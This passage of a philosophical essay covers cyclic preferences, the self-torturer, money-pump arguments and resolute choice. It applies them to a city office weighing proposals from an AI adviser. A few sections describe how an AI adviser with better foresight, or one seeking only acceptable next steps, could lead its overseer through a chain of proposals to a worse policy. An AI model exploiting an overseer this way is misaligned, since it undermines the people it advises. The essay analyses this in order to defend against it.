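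Each setting gets a single figure, so the results can't form a cycle. Alice stops at the setting with the highest figure, and if her preferences have really changed, she no longer wants to advance. But few people could put a figure on years of pain accurately enough to tell 300 from 301, so the method would probably identify a range of good settings, and the choice within it would still be arbitrary.

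An overseer could use the same method without needing such precision. It could collect several proposed states, shuffle them and have reviewers judge each one against the state at the start of the chain. A loss of privacy too small to notice at each step would then be easier to see.

### Why keep to a stopping point

Duncan MacIntosh, whose view Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, thinks it is not irrational to follow cyclic preferences. At each step, the self-torturer can choose whichever of the two settings he prefers. If he ends up at 1,000 and would pay to return to 0, that is just where his preferences lead. On this view, he has no reason to stop anywhere. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he also has attitudes towards the series as a whole. If he could choose freely among all 1,001 settings, he would never choose the last.

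For cases with vague boundaries, MacIntosh proposes picking a number at random within a safe range and making sure to stop there. MacIntosh accepts that nothing makes 300 a better stopping point than 301. But if the self-torturer picks 300, he may still wonder when he gets there why he should stop at a random number.

The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that the self-torturer would regret going on. If he abandons his plan at one setting, he has little reason to expect he will keep any later plan, so he can expect to slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a rational person need not expect this. If he plans to stop at 25 but changes his mind and stops at 26, he is $10,000 richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what he did wrong.

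This objection works for someone who can stop whenever he likes, as Quinn assumes the self-torturer can, but it is weaker for an institution. If a city office makes one exception to its limit on data collection, its staff may cite that exception when the next proposal arrives. Whether Bratman's prediction holds then depends on how the office behaves, and its record of earlier exceptions would be good evidence.

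White has a different objection to all solutions that rely on a plan. Suppose the self-torturer makes no plan and assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he keeps taking the money and ends up at 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he hasn't broken any plan. White argues that failing to plan isn't his main mistake, because someone who made no plan and still stopped in good time would have avoided the main mistake.

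White therefore proposes that the self-torturer should act *as if* he had made a plan. He may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan he could reasonably have adopted at the start. White provisionally uses Carlson's method to identify reasonable plans, so the choice of 300 is as arbitrary as before. But White gives a better reason to stay there. When the self-torturer moves from 300 to 301, he also completes a move from 0 to 301, and he is responsible for that whole move. If he couldn't defend going from 0 to 301 when he might have stopped earlier, the fact that 301 is better than 300 doesn't excuse him.

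White uses an example about a promise to argue that this isn't the mistake of worrying about sunk costs, even though the self-torturer can no longer return to the earlier settings. You have promised to buy milk on the way home, an errand minor enough to skip if the nearby shop happened to close early. Instead, you go for a drink with friends and miss the shop's closing time. You now have to walk to a more distant shop, even though the walk is just as inconvenient as it would have been if the shop had closed early, because you have to answer for both choices together. White's rule also allows Barry to accept his injection, because a single offer isn't part of a longer series that he could have planned for.

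The rule applies only if the person could have foreseen the later choices well enough to plan for them and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly. An overseer whose adviser reveals one proposal at a time may not meet this condition. But White notes that a general plan requires less foresight than a detailed one. The city office can't plan its response to a proposal it hasn't seen, but it can decide how much privacy it is willing to lose in total.

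White's rule may also give no guidance to someone who has already gone too far. It isn't clear whether planning to stop at 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999. White suggests that the original plans may then no longer matter, but that plans the person could have made later might.

### Stopping anywhere acceptable

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the search for one correct stopping point is a mistake. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Finishing it takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary, and there is often something more enjoyable to do. A writer who always does the more enjoyable thing will never finish, and will have acted irrationally over the whole period even if no single hour off was irrational.

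They call goals like this vague projects, and say that the self-torturer has two, living a relatively pain-free life and making enough money. He may refuse an offer he prefers to accept because he wants to avoid pain, but he can't refuse every offer, because he also wants money. He is rational if he ends up with an acceptable level of pain and an acceptable amount of money. Nothing has to distinguish his stopping point from the next setting, and he may go one step further than he intended as long as he stops in time. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum also rejects the idea that there must be a last moment at which someone can stop listening to the radio without spoiling their baking.

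White finds this incomplete. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office starts leaking radiation, and you could easily finish your article at home. Working on the article is part of a vague project, but that doesn't make it reasonable to stay. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept such exceptions. White replies that they need a principle for identifying them, and that the most natural one would lead the self-torturer to the highest setting. Under that principle, you should choose an option that substantially helps one project if refusing it would make no appreciable difference to any other, and every advance of the dial meets that condition.

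Tenenbaum and Raffman show why memory matters by imagining an amnesiac who forgets each advance, thinks an accident caused his pain and expects no further offers. He accepts every offer and suffers just as much as the ordinary self-torturer, but he doesn't seem irrational. An automated gate that keeps no record of earlier versions of a system is in a similar position.

Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) offers a way to say which outcomes are acceptable. According to Thoma's *Preferences* (2024), Andreou thinks people rank options against each other and also place them in categories, such as "great", "good" or "terrible". The boundaries are vague, so no single advance clearly moves the self-torturer into a lower category, but a series of advances can. Andreou holds that it is irrational to end up in a lower category than one could have reached. The self-torturer may stop at any setting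 in the highest category and has no reason to single one out. He also doesn't have to keep to a particular setting, as long as he stops before leaving the category.

Budolfson objects that the self-torturer may not be able to tell when he has entered the highest category, so he could have too little evidence to justify stopping at its lower end. Budolfson adds that if there is a best setting, it would explain the categories, since the settings around it would be the great ones.

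Thoma uses a rule from voting theory to argue that preferences alone can rule out the worst outcomes. Option A *covers* option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything he likes less than B. The rule is never to end up with a covered option when one could have foreseen it. Setting 300 would normally cover setting 1,000, because the self-torturer prefers 300 to 1,000 and to anything he likes less than 1,000, such as 999.

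Among the city office's four policies, P0 covers P3, because P3 beats only P2 and P0 beats both P2 and P3. No policy covers P0, P1 or P2. The rule would have kept the office from ending up with P3, even though the office's method of comparing policies still produced a cycle. However, the rule gives no reason to choose any one of the other three policies over the rest.

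## Money pumps and what foresight can prevent

Unlike the self-torturer, who is paid for every step, the victim of a money pump pays for each step and ends up with what they already had. The original example comes from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays $1,000 more. The dean takes a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to return to the full one. The candidate now has the original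 offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

The money-pump argument claims that people with cyclic preferences can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. Critics have disputed both claims, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Both matter to an overseer because the remedy for a loss depends on its cause. If the overseer compares options badly, it should change its method. If it didn't know what the adviser would propose next, asking the adviser may be enough.

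### The standard pump

In the standard pump, the victim starts with A, and the exploiter offers three swaps in turn, A for C, then C for B, then B for a soured version of A. If the victim refuses one, the exploiter leaves. The city office's chain has this form, with P0 as A, P1 as C, P2 as B and P3 as the soured version of P0. A myopic office accepts all three offers and ends with P3.

The last swap works only if someone who prefers A to B would still prefer A after paying some small amount for it. Otherwise the victim could escape by refusing to pay for any swap. The office's rule easily meets this condition, because P3 is a full point worse than P0 on every criterion and still beats P2.

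Foresight stops this pump, which is why the office that used backward induction refused P2 and kept P1. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) shows that the same reasoning works against standard pumps of any length. People who use backward induction know where an acceptance will lead, so they accept the first offer only if they prefer that result to what they have. They also stop before completing a full round, because they would otherwise pay more for an option they could have kept earlier.

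Many philosophers concluded that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Rabinowicz agreed until 1997, when he discovered one that works against people who use backward induction.

### An exploiter who keeps asking

A refusal ends the standard pump, but in Rabinowicz's version the exploiter repeats the refused offer. Suppose the adviser will make exactly three offers, each for the policy after the office's current one in the chain from P0 to P3.

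The office will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because it prefers each policy to the one before it. At the second offer, it can therefore predict that it will later move one step further. If it has P1, accepting P2 leads to P3 and refusing leads to P2, so it accepts. If it still has P0, accepting P1 leads to P2 and refusing leads to P1, so it also accepts. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to P3 and refusing leads to P2. The office prefers P3 to P2, so it accepts this offer and the next two. It ends with P3 even though it foresaw the whole series.

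Each refusal only shortens the chain by one step, and the office always prefers the longer chain, so the result holds for any number of offers. The adviser could continue from P3 to (6,6,2), (7,3,3) and (4,4,4), and reach (2,2,2) after twelve offers. If the adviser could make only one offer, the office would end with P1. A strict limit on the number of proposals would therefore protect the office, even though foresight doesn't.

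This reasoning has a weakness. Backward induction requires the office to predict what it would do after refusing the first offer, but if refusing was a mistake, the office would then have some reason to doubt that it would choose correctly next time. The same doubt can apply to accepting. Suppose the office predicts that if it accepted P1, it would then wrongly refuse P2 twice, but that if it refused P1, it would choose correctly and end with P2. It should then refuse P1, because it prefers P2. Accepting P1 would be a mistake, so the office predicts errors only after an earlier error. An office that chooses rationally could therefore make this prediction without contradiction, and it would avoid P3.

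Rabinowicz replies that a confident chooser could dismiss one or two past errors as isolated slips. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, answers that this reply doesn't help choosers who were less confident to begin with, and that two slips in a row would look like more than coincidence.

### An offer to lose at once

A later pump avoids this problem. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes the Upfront Money Pump, which reverses the order of the offers and ends the series as soon as the victim accepts one. In the office's case, the adviser offers P3 first, then P2 if the office refuses, then P1 if it refuses again. An office that refuses all three keeps P0.

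Backward induction gives the following result:

1. After refusing P3 and P2, the office would choose between P1 and P0. It would take P1.
2. After refusing only P3, the office would therefore choose between taking P2 now and getting P1 later. It would take P2.
3. At the start, the office therefore chooses between taking P3 now and getting P2 later. It takes P3.

The office accepts a policy that is worse than P0 on speed, cost and privacy, although it could have kept P0 by refusing three times. A myopic office would do better because it would compare each offer only with P0, so it would refuse P3 and P2 and accept P1.

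| Series of offers | Myopic office ends with | Office using backward induction ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | P3 | P1 |
| Repeated | P3 | P3 |
| Upfront | P1 | P3 |

The loss can be as large as the exploiter likes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that if a one-cent difference in price never changes the victim's preferences, a long enough series of offers leads the victim to pay over a million dollars at the first offer for what they already have.

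This pump needs weaker assumptions about later rationality because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Suppose the office could refuse both P3 and P2 without making a mistake. It would still be choosing rationally when the adviser offered P1, so it would accept. But it prefers P2 to P1, so refusing P2 would have been a mistake. Now suppose it could refuse P3 without making a mistake. It would then take P2. But it prefers P3 to P2, so refusing P3 would also have been a mistake. The argument assumes only that an office that has made no mistakes will keep choosing rationally and can count on doing so, and it needs no assumption about what the office would do after a mistake.

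Dougherty proposes a pump that doesn't use backward induction. His customer has a pint each of three flavours of ice cream and prefers them in a cycle. The office could face the same problem if it had three branches of equal size, running P0, P1 and P2. The adviser offers to move the first branch to P1, the second to P2 and the third to P3. If the office judges each branch separately, it prefers each change whatever it does about the others. But afterwards its branches run P1, P2 and P3, so overall it has exchanged P0 for P3. Predicting its other choices doesn't help, because refusing one change doesn't make the others less attractive.

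This pump is less general than the others because it works only if the goods come in separate units, the person's preferences about one unit don't depend on the rest, and one decision doesn't influence another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that an early choice could make someone less rational later, which would break the last condition.

Foresight can also make someone with cyclic preferences miss a sure gain. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series in which such a person refuses the first step. If the office started at P3 and the adviser offered P2, then P1, then P0, the office would refuse P2. It prefers P3 to P2 and knows that if it took P2, it would then refuse P1. It therefore stays with P3, although P0 is better in every respect.

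### What the argument assumes

The standard pump works only on people who don't look ahead. The arguments based on the repeated and upfront pumps instead assume that the chooser knows the whole series in advance and uses that knowledge, and that the chooser's preferences stay the same throughout. They also assume that people shouldn't knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free, and that each choice depends only on what the chooser can still reach, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls decision-tree separability.

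*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects to this last condition on the grounds that the argument treats people as if they had no memory, when they could look at the whole tree and choose accordingly. However, under the condition, an office can still remember P0, but this memory should not affect a later choice between P2 and P3 once P0 is no longer available. Supporters of resolute choice disagree because they think an earlier plan can give someone a reason to refuse P3.

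In the upfront pump, P0 stays available until the end, and the office loses it only because it would later choose P1. One might object that the office can't control its later choices, so keeping P0 isn't really an option at the start and taking P3 is sensible. Gustafsson accepts that the first choice may be rational given the office's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they make P0 unavailable.

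The office might also adopt a rule that forbids any offer leading to a covered option, if it can avoid such an option. P0 covers P3, so the office would refuse P3 and then take P2, which avoids a pure loss. Gustafsson replies that the office still prefers P3 to P2, so the proof that refusing P3 is a mistake still applies. *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a pump using lotteries in which every route leads to an option that the rule would exclude, so the rule offers no protection.

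Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone into such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. This makes sense if rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But an overseer deciding how much protection to put in place also has to consider how likely each series of proposals is. The upfront pump starts with a proposal that is worse in every respect than the current policy, which would probably arouse suspicion. The standard and repeated pumps look much more like ordinary advice.

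Even if all these assumptions hold, Mongin points out that the classic pump applies only to strict cycles, and transitivity can fail without one. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson extends the argument to such cases with lotteries. Suppose a draw has three possible results, and there are three tickets:

| Ticket | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
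|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Ticket X gives a better prize than Y under two of the three results and an equally good one under the third. The same is true of Y compared with Z, and of Z compared with X. If people should prefer a ticket that is sometimes better and never worse, the person has a strict cycle of preferences over the tickets, and the upfront pump applies. Exploiting someone who can't rank A and C at all would require a different pump.

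### Describing the options differently

Some apparent cycles disappear when we describe the options more fully. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if it is Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two options, and his preferences needn't form a cycle. Voorhoeve used the same method to defend transitivity in the health service example.

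The office could try this against the upfront pump by saying that it prefers P3 to P2 in general, but not when accepting P3 means giving up a free chance to keep P0. It would then refuse P3. *A confusion about preference orderings*, another LessWrong post, notes that money-pump arguments rely on descriptions coarse enough that past trades don't affect present preferences.

But if every difference in circumstances could create a new option, no preferences would count as cyclic, and the ban on cycles would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore treats two descriptions as different options only if it is rational to care about the difference. Maurice can rationally care about cowardice. But once the office can no longer get P0, its loss is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to let this count against P3. He says the same about the start of the upfront pump, because the office can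 already predict that it won't keep P0.

White's account of the self-torturer suggests a different answer. If an office is responsible for the whole move from its starting point, it has to justify exchanging P0 for P3 as well as preferring P3 to P2. This is a plausible standard for a public body, because citizens will compare the new policy with the one they had before.

### Whether the argument needs a series

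In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the series of trades was unnecessary to show that the cycle is a defect. If the candidate had to choose among all three professorships at once, they would prefer another post to whichever one they chose. The cycle would therefore be a defect even if nobody tried to exploit it or the candidate escaped the dean.

Levy replies that preferences between two options don't settle what someone prefers when there are three. Someone may prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is available too. Maurice can happily choose Rome when offered all three of his options, even if the cycle is real and describing the options more finely doesn't remove it.

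Piper (2014) objects in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If the candidate chooses once from the three posts, the chosen post is the one they most prefer. A conflicting preference could only come from an earlier choice, which would make the choices a series. Piper concludes that remembering past choices and planning future ones remain relevant responses to the pump. The argument depends on the theory that choices determine preferences, which Piper attributes to Davidson and his co-authors. It is weaker if preferences are dispositions to rank options, as Gustafsson now defines them, and weaker still for the city office, because its written rule contains the cycle before any proposal arrives.

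An overseer can use Levy's point more directly. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still make a justified choice from the full set of options, and vicious if not. Someone with a benign cycle can still be caught by the repeated pump, because the exploiter only ever offers two options at a time. The office's rule for pairs doesn't identify a winner among all four policies. But if the office has another reasonable way to choose from the full set, it can avoid the pump by asking to see all the policies and making one final choice.

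### Defences of cyclic preferences

Rabinowicz accepts that people with foresight can be money-pumped but denies that this proves their preferences irrational. We can judge an attitude by its consequences or by the reasons for it, and one held for good reasons may still have bad consequences.

He illustrates this with a person who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of brainwashing that would make them too sceptical about some claim. They now think the claim would be 75 percent likely to be true even if this happened, but after the brainwashing they would put it at 50 percent. A bookmaker sells them two tickets at prices that are fair by their present beliefs. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen. If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker buys back the second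 ticket for $10, which now seems fair to the person, so they make $4 on the first ticket and lose $5 on the second. If it doesn't happen, they lose the $1 they paid for the first ticket. They lose $1 either way, even though it is reasonable to distrust the judgement they would have after brainwashing.

Rabinowicz grants that the comparison is imperfect, since people with cyclic preferences don't expect their preferences to get worse. He adds the example of a married couple with shared assets. The wife ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* last, while the husband prefers *z* to *y*. An exploiter can trade with each of them in turn until they are back to what they started with, although neither has cyclic preferences.

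The office can suffer the same loss if different officials approve different proposals. Suppose a finance official cares only about cost and a service manager only about speed. In the standard series, the finance official accepts P1 because it is cheaper than P0, and the manager accepts P2 because it is faster than P1. The finance official then accepts P3 because it is cheaper than P2, although both officials would have preferred P0 to P3.

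Foresight might not protect them. In the upfront series, suppose the finance official decides on P3 and P1, and the manager decides on P2. The finance official knows that if the office refuses P3, the manager will take P2, the most expensive of the four policies. So the finance official accepts P3 at once. Each official has chosen sensibly. The problem is how the office divides up its decisions, so making each official's preferences more consistent wouldn't help.

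A different defence starts from risky options. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) points out that a person comparing such options can face a cycle much like Condorcet's, because "more likely to turn out better than" isn't always transitive. Suppose three procedures give the following scores, each with equal probability:

| Procedure | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
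| L | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| M | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the results are independent, K has a five-in-nine chance of beating L, L has the same chance of beating M, and M has the same chance of beating K. An office that always switched to the more likely winner could therefore cycle through all three forever. The averages show that it would gain nothing, and it would lose if each switch cost money. This is a good reason not to approve a series of changes by asking which of two procedures will probably do better, even if that test is reasonable for a single choice.

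### What the adviser knows

A money pump can show irrationality only if the exploiter knows no more than the victim. Rabinowicz explains that fully rational people can lose to someone with better information, so such a loss proves nothing about their preferences. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* includes this condition in its description of these arguments, saying that the clever bookmaker "doesn't know more than the agent himself".

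An AI adviser may not meet this condition. It might have worked out how the office would respond to hundreds of possible proposals while revealing only the next one. If the office then ends up with P3, the loss shows that it was exposed to an adviser that knew more, but doesn't by itself show that the office was irrational. The office's rule is in fact cyclic, but one has to inspect the rule to find that out. One could also give the office the full list of offers. If it still ends up with P3, lack of information wasn't the only problem.

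The adviser doesn't need bad intentions either. Dougherty imagines the ice-cream seller as a kindly old man who wants people to have the flavour they like and lets them decide how little to pay. The customer still loses just as much money. An AI adviser that only looked for the next proposal the office would accept could likewise lead it from P0 to P3 without intending harm. The office's payment could be the cost of retraining staff and rewriting forms after every change, which it would bear even if it eventually returned to P0.

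An overseer who follows a single fixed ranking of the options can't be led in a circle, so if the scores are accurate, the ranking protects the overseer even from an adviser that knows more about what is coming. But a ranking isn't enough if the series of proposals has no end. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an exploiter who offers a larger sum of money each time, without limit. The victim may stop at any point and keep the money, but someone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay extra. Each step looks like an improvement to anyone who prefers more money to less. Gustafsson replies that accepting every offer can't be rational, since someone who expected to do that should refuse the first one. He tentatively recommends taking no money, because any other stopping point would be arbitrary. But if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that an arbitrary stopping point can be reasonable,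 the victim could accept ten offers, stop, and be better off. An overseer can avoid the difficulty by setting a last date for proposals, after which the current policy stands.

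## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan against later preferences

No series of offers can pump an office that refuses them all. In the upfront pump, the adviser offers P3, then P2, then P1. An office that plans to refuse all three and keeps to the plan still has P0 at the end. If the office can count on itself to refuse to the end, the first two refusals agree with its rule, because P0 beats both P3 and P2 in a direct comparison. Only the third refusal goes against the rule, because P1 is faster and cheaper than P0.

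The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser surveys all the outcomes in the decision tree, adopts a plan that leads to a good one, and carries it out without deliberating again at each node. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this means giving up decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. One commenter objected that anyone who drops the principle will sometimes pass up an available option that they prefer.

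The office can't work out from the theory which plan to adopt. Its rule ranks P0, P1 and P2 in a cycle, so none of the three is best. As Rabinowicz points out, McClennen assumes that people can always find an acceptable option in the full set, whatever their pairwise preferences are. The office could choose by total score, which ranks P0 first.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen compares one person at different times to several people who can all gain by working together. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) quotes him as saying that a person can achieve "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

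*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma, 2017) illustrates the idea with a worker who likes to watch an episode of a TV series on her coffee break. Beforehand, she prefers one episode to none, and none to two, because two would keep her from finishing her work. After the first episode, she wants a second. If she uses backward induction, she foresees this and watches nothing. If she is resolute, she watches one episode and stops. She prefers one episode to none at every point, so her earlier and later selves both do better with resolve than with foresight alone. McClennen considers resolve rational for this reason.

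The office is in a similar position. Without a plan, it ends the upfront pump with P3, and its rule ranks P0 above P3 at every node. Even the officials who have to turn down P1 do better than they would have without a plan.

David Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion by assessing methods of deciding instead of single choices. Thoma explains his argument with David Hume's example of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return, but the first farmer would rather not help once his own crop is in. If the first farmer always does what he prefers at the time, both men harvest alone, though both would prefer to help each other. Gauthier concludes that the first farmer should use a method that lets him keep his word. When his turn to help comes, he should ask whether keeping his word leaves him better off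 than if he had never given it.

For the office, the relevant comparison is with P3, which it would have taken at once without a plan. A plan to keep P0 passes Gauthier's test, as does a plan to hold out for P1. A plan to take P2 fails because P3 is better than P2 on cost and privacy.

Thoma rejects both arguments as defences of resisting temptation. Her objection to Gauthier is that a tempted person's preferences change. One method looks best to the worker before the coffee break, but after the first episode she would favour a method that allowed her just one exception. The objection doesn't apply to the office, whose rule stays the same throughout the money pump. A money pump is closer to the farmers' case, in which constant preferences provide a standard for comparing methods.

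Thoma argues against McClennen that a person's selves can't cooperate as two people can. If they are separate agents, the later self never agreed to the plan. Thoma imagines a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without any agreement. It might be nice to return the favour, but the farmer's own ends may give him no reason to. If the selves are stages of a single agent, the later preferences replace the earlier ones. McClennen's comparison requires the earlier preferences to keep their force and the later self to regard the plan as its own. Thoma doesn't see how both conditions could hold.

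An office may meet these conditions better than a person does. The officials who made the plan and those who must refuse P1 may be different people with different preferences, but the plan is still the same office's decision. Natalie Gold proposes a different solution for individuals. She argues that in standard decision theory, the agents who make up a person over time can try to influence later agents but have no rational way to exert willpower. Gold adds team reasoning, a theory of cooperation in groups, which allows an agent to reason as part of a team as well as individually. A later self that reasoned this way could have a reason to refuse P1 that it would otherwise lack.

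### What happens when the office refuses P1

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how a plan is supposed to make someone turn down an offer like P1. He finds several answers in the literature and objects to all of them.

The simplest answer is that the office prefers P1 and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the description of an outcome should include everything the chooser cares about, so someone who prefers P1 all things considered has no reason left to refuse it. One might reply, following Gauthier, that keeping P0 is better than the P3 the office would have had without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan but isn't a reason to complete it, because deviating now would give the office P1, not P3.

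A better reply is that preferences between outcomes don't settle what it is rational to choose. Thoma argues that rational choice should serve more basic desires, which preferences can misrepresent. If the office's rule badly summarizes its concerns about speed, cost and privacy, refusing P1 may serve those concerns better than following the rule. Refusing does serve them better by total score, since P0 scores 18 and P1 scores 17.

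In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) holds that a rational agent, even when choosing resolutely, never acts against his current preferences about what to do. But these can differ from his preferences between outcomes considered separately. The office may rank P1 above P0 when it compares only the two policies, yet prefer refusing P1 once it has adopted a plan. Gustafsson objects to plans that work by changing preferences because the change seems to be an admission that the old preferences were defective, and because its disadvantages may be too great.

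On another view, adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate from it, so the office can't accept P1 when the offer comes. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can usually still break it. The story of Ulysses doesn't answer this objection, because he had his crew tie him to the mast, and the rope rather than the plan alone kept him from following the Sirens' song.

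Resolute choosers might also have a second-order preference for being steadfast that outweighs their ordinary preference for P1. Gustafsson replies that if people care about keeping commitments, this belongs in their overall preferences along with everything else they care about, so a separate level of preferences is unnecessary.

Defenders of resolute choice can accept this point and include the plan in the description of the outcomes. The office then chooses between "P0, as planned" and "P1, by breaking the plan". It can consistently prefer the first, even though it would take P1 if it had made no plan. Gustafsson objects that a past decision is not in itself something to care about. The office's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply when only P0 and P1 remain, and it preferred P1 to P0 even when it made the plan.

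An example from the economist Mark Machina suggests that the past can matter. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother prefers giving the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly.

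His answer allows for some institutional plans. Suppose the office has promised to keep P0 for two years, and applicants have relied on this. Switching to P1 would then break the promise, and the office can rationally care about that. A plan that nobody else knows about gives it no such reason to keep P0.

### If escape requires new preferences

Suppose adopting the plan does change the office's preferences, so that it no longer wants P1. It then keeps P0 and pays nothing. Gustafsson comments that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the office has to abandon its cyclic preferences to escape the pump, that seems to confirm that they were irrational.

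In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Elliott Thornley presents Gustafsson's objections as a dilemma. Resolute choosers either act against their preferences, which seems irrational, or change them, which doesn't defend the preferences they had. The post's author replied with the example of an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth of wealth, which is a preference about the whole series of bets. The investor never changes this preference or acts against it, though someone who considers each bet separately might think otherwise.

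The post is about preferences over risky options, but one could similarly defend the office by saying that it always cared about the whole path from P0. This defense avoids the dilemma only by denying that the office ever had cyclic preferences about where to end up. The denial might be true of an official who had always judged proposals by where the series would lead, but it isn't true of an office whose written rule compares each proposal only with the current policy.

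McClennen replies that preferences may reasonably depend on context. He accepts that some context-dependent preferences are irrational, such as those that change with the wording of a question, but thinks others are useful and therefore rational. The office could then prefer P1 to P0 in an isolated choice and P0 to P1 during a series of offers, without either preference being a mistake. However, usefulness may not be enough to make a preference rational. If someone offered the office a large grant for preferring P3, that preference would be useful, but the grant wouldn't make P3 a better procedure.

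Thoma's work suggests a stronger defence. If preferences summarize more basic desires, several rankings may summarize the same desires equally well. A person could then keep cyclic preferences for most purposes and adjust them temporarily when facing a money pump. This wouldn't show that their usual preferences were wrong. Thoma concludes that people have an instrumental reason to avoid cyclic preferences altogether only if they want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

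A public office usually has good reason to want this stability. Applicants need to predict its decisions, and they could hardly do so if officials changed the rule whenever they suspected a pump. Thoma's defence therefore helps an individual more than an office.

An overseer can accept Gustafsson's conclusion more easily than a philosopher defending cyclic preferences, because the overseer wants to avoid ending up with P3 and can do so whether or not its old rule was rational. If it has a better rule, such as adding up the scores, it should use that rule for all its decisions. Resolve is more useful to an overseer that still finds each of its pairwise comparisons convincing after careful thought, as many people do with Temkin's examples. Such an overseer has no better ranking to replace them, but it can still plan where to stop.

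### The price of binding oneself

Gustafsson's objection about cost applies both to changing one's preferences and to removing one's ability to deviate. A decision tree should show every available option, so if the office can bind itself before the first offer, the tree needs another branch. The original pump has no such branch, so binding can't help there. Even when the branch exists, binding may be costly.

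Suppose that the office could bind itself to refuse all three offers, but that doing so would lower its score on every criterion by half a point. It would end with (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), which beats both P3 and P2, so the office should bind itself. If binding lowered each score by one and a half points, the office would end with (4.5, 4.5, 4.5). P3 is better on every criterion, so the office would take P3, as it would if it had no way to bind itself.

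One such case is enough for Gustafsson's argument, but an overseer only has to consider the loss it is likely to face from a commitment. Keeping P0 instead of P3 is worth three points in total score, so a commitment that loses fewer than three points is worth having.

However, the office shouldn't use its own rule to decide whether binding itself is worth the loss. Suppose that binding itself would reduce its speed score from 6 to 0 and leave the other scores unchanged. The result, (0, 6, 6), beats both P3 and P2 on cost and privacy, so the rule favours binding, even though the total is only 12, compared with 15 for P3. The flaw that exposes the office to bad proposals can also make it give up too much for protection against them.

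Rabinowicz denies that a plan always adds a branch to the tree. A plan would add one if adopting it settled everything in a single decision, but a resolute person can still deviate at every node and must decide each time whether to carry out the plan. This is a good reply on behalf of resolve, which leaves the later choices open, but it doesn't apply to binding, which removes them. It also raises again the question of why someone who prefers P1, and can still have it, should refuse it.

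Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires people to be resolute. Self-control varies from person to person, tends to be stronger over short periods, and improves with training. It is desirable, and whether people have it affects what they should do. But someone who lacks it can still make each decision rationally, given the beliefs and values they have at the time.

### Planning with limited self-control

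Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposes wise choice, which combines foresight with resolve. The chooser considers each plan, asks whether she would follow it if she adopted it, and picks the best of those she would follow. Wise choice drops backward induction's assumption that earlier plans have no influence on later preferences. It also drops the assumption behind resolute choice, which treats the whole decision tree as a single choice between plans and so assumes that people can carry out whatever plan they adopt.

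In the upfront pump, an office that can't keep resolutions has only two realistic plans. It can take P3, which it prefers, or refuse P3 and then take P2. An office that reliably keeps its resolutions can also plan to wait for P1 or to keep P0.

Misjudging self-control matters more in some pumps than in others. If the office plans to keep P0 in the upfront pump but gives in along the way, it ends with P2 or P1, which both have a higher total than P3. In the standard pump, an office that plans to stop at P2 but gives in ends with P3. An office that doubts its resolve should therefore avoid plans that bring it within one step of the worst outcome.

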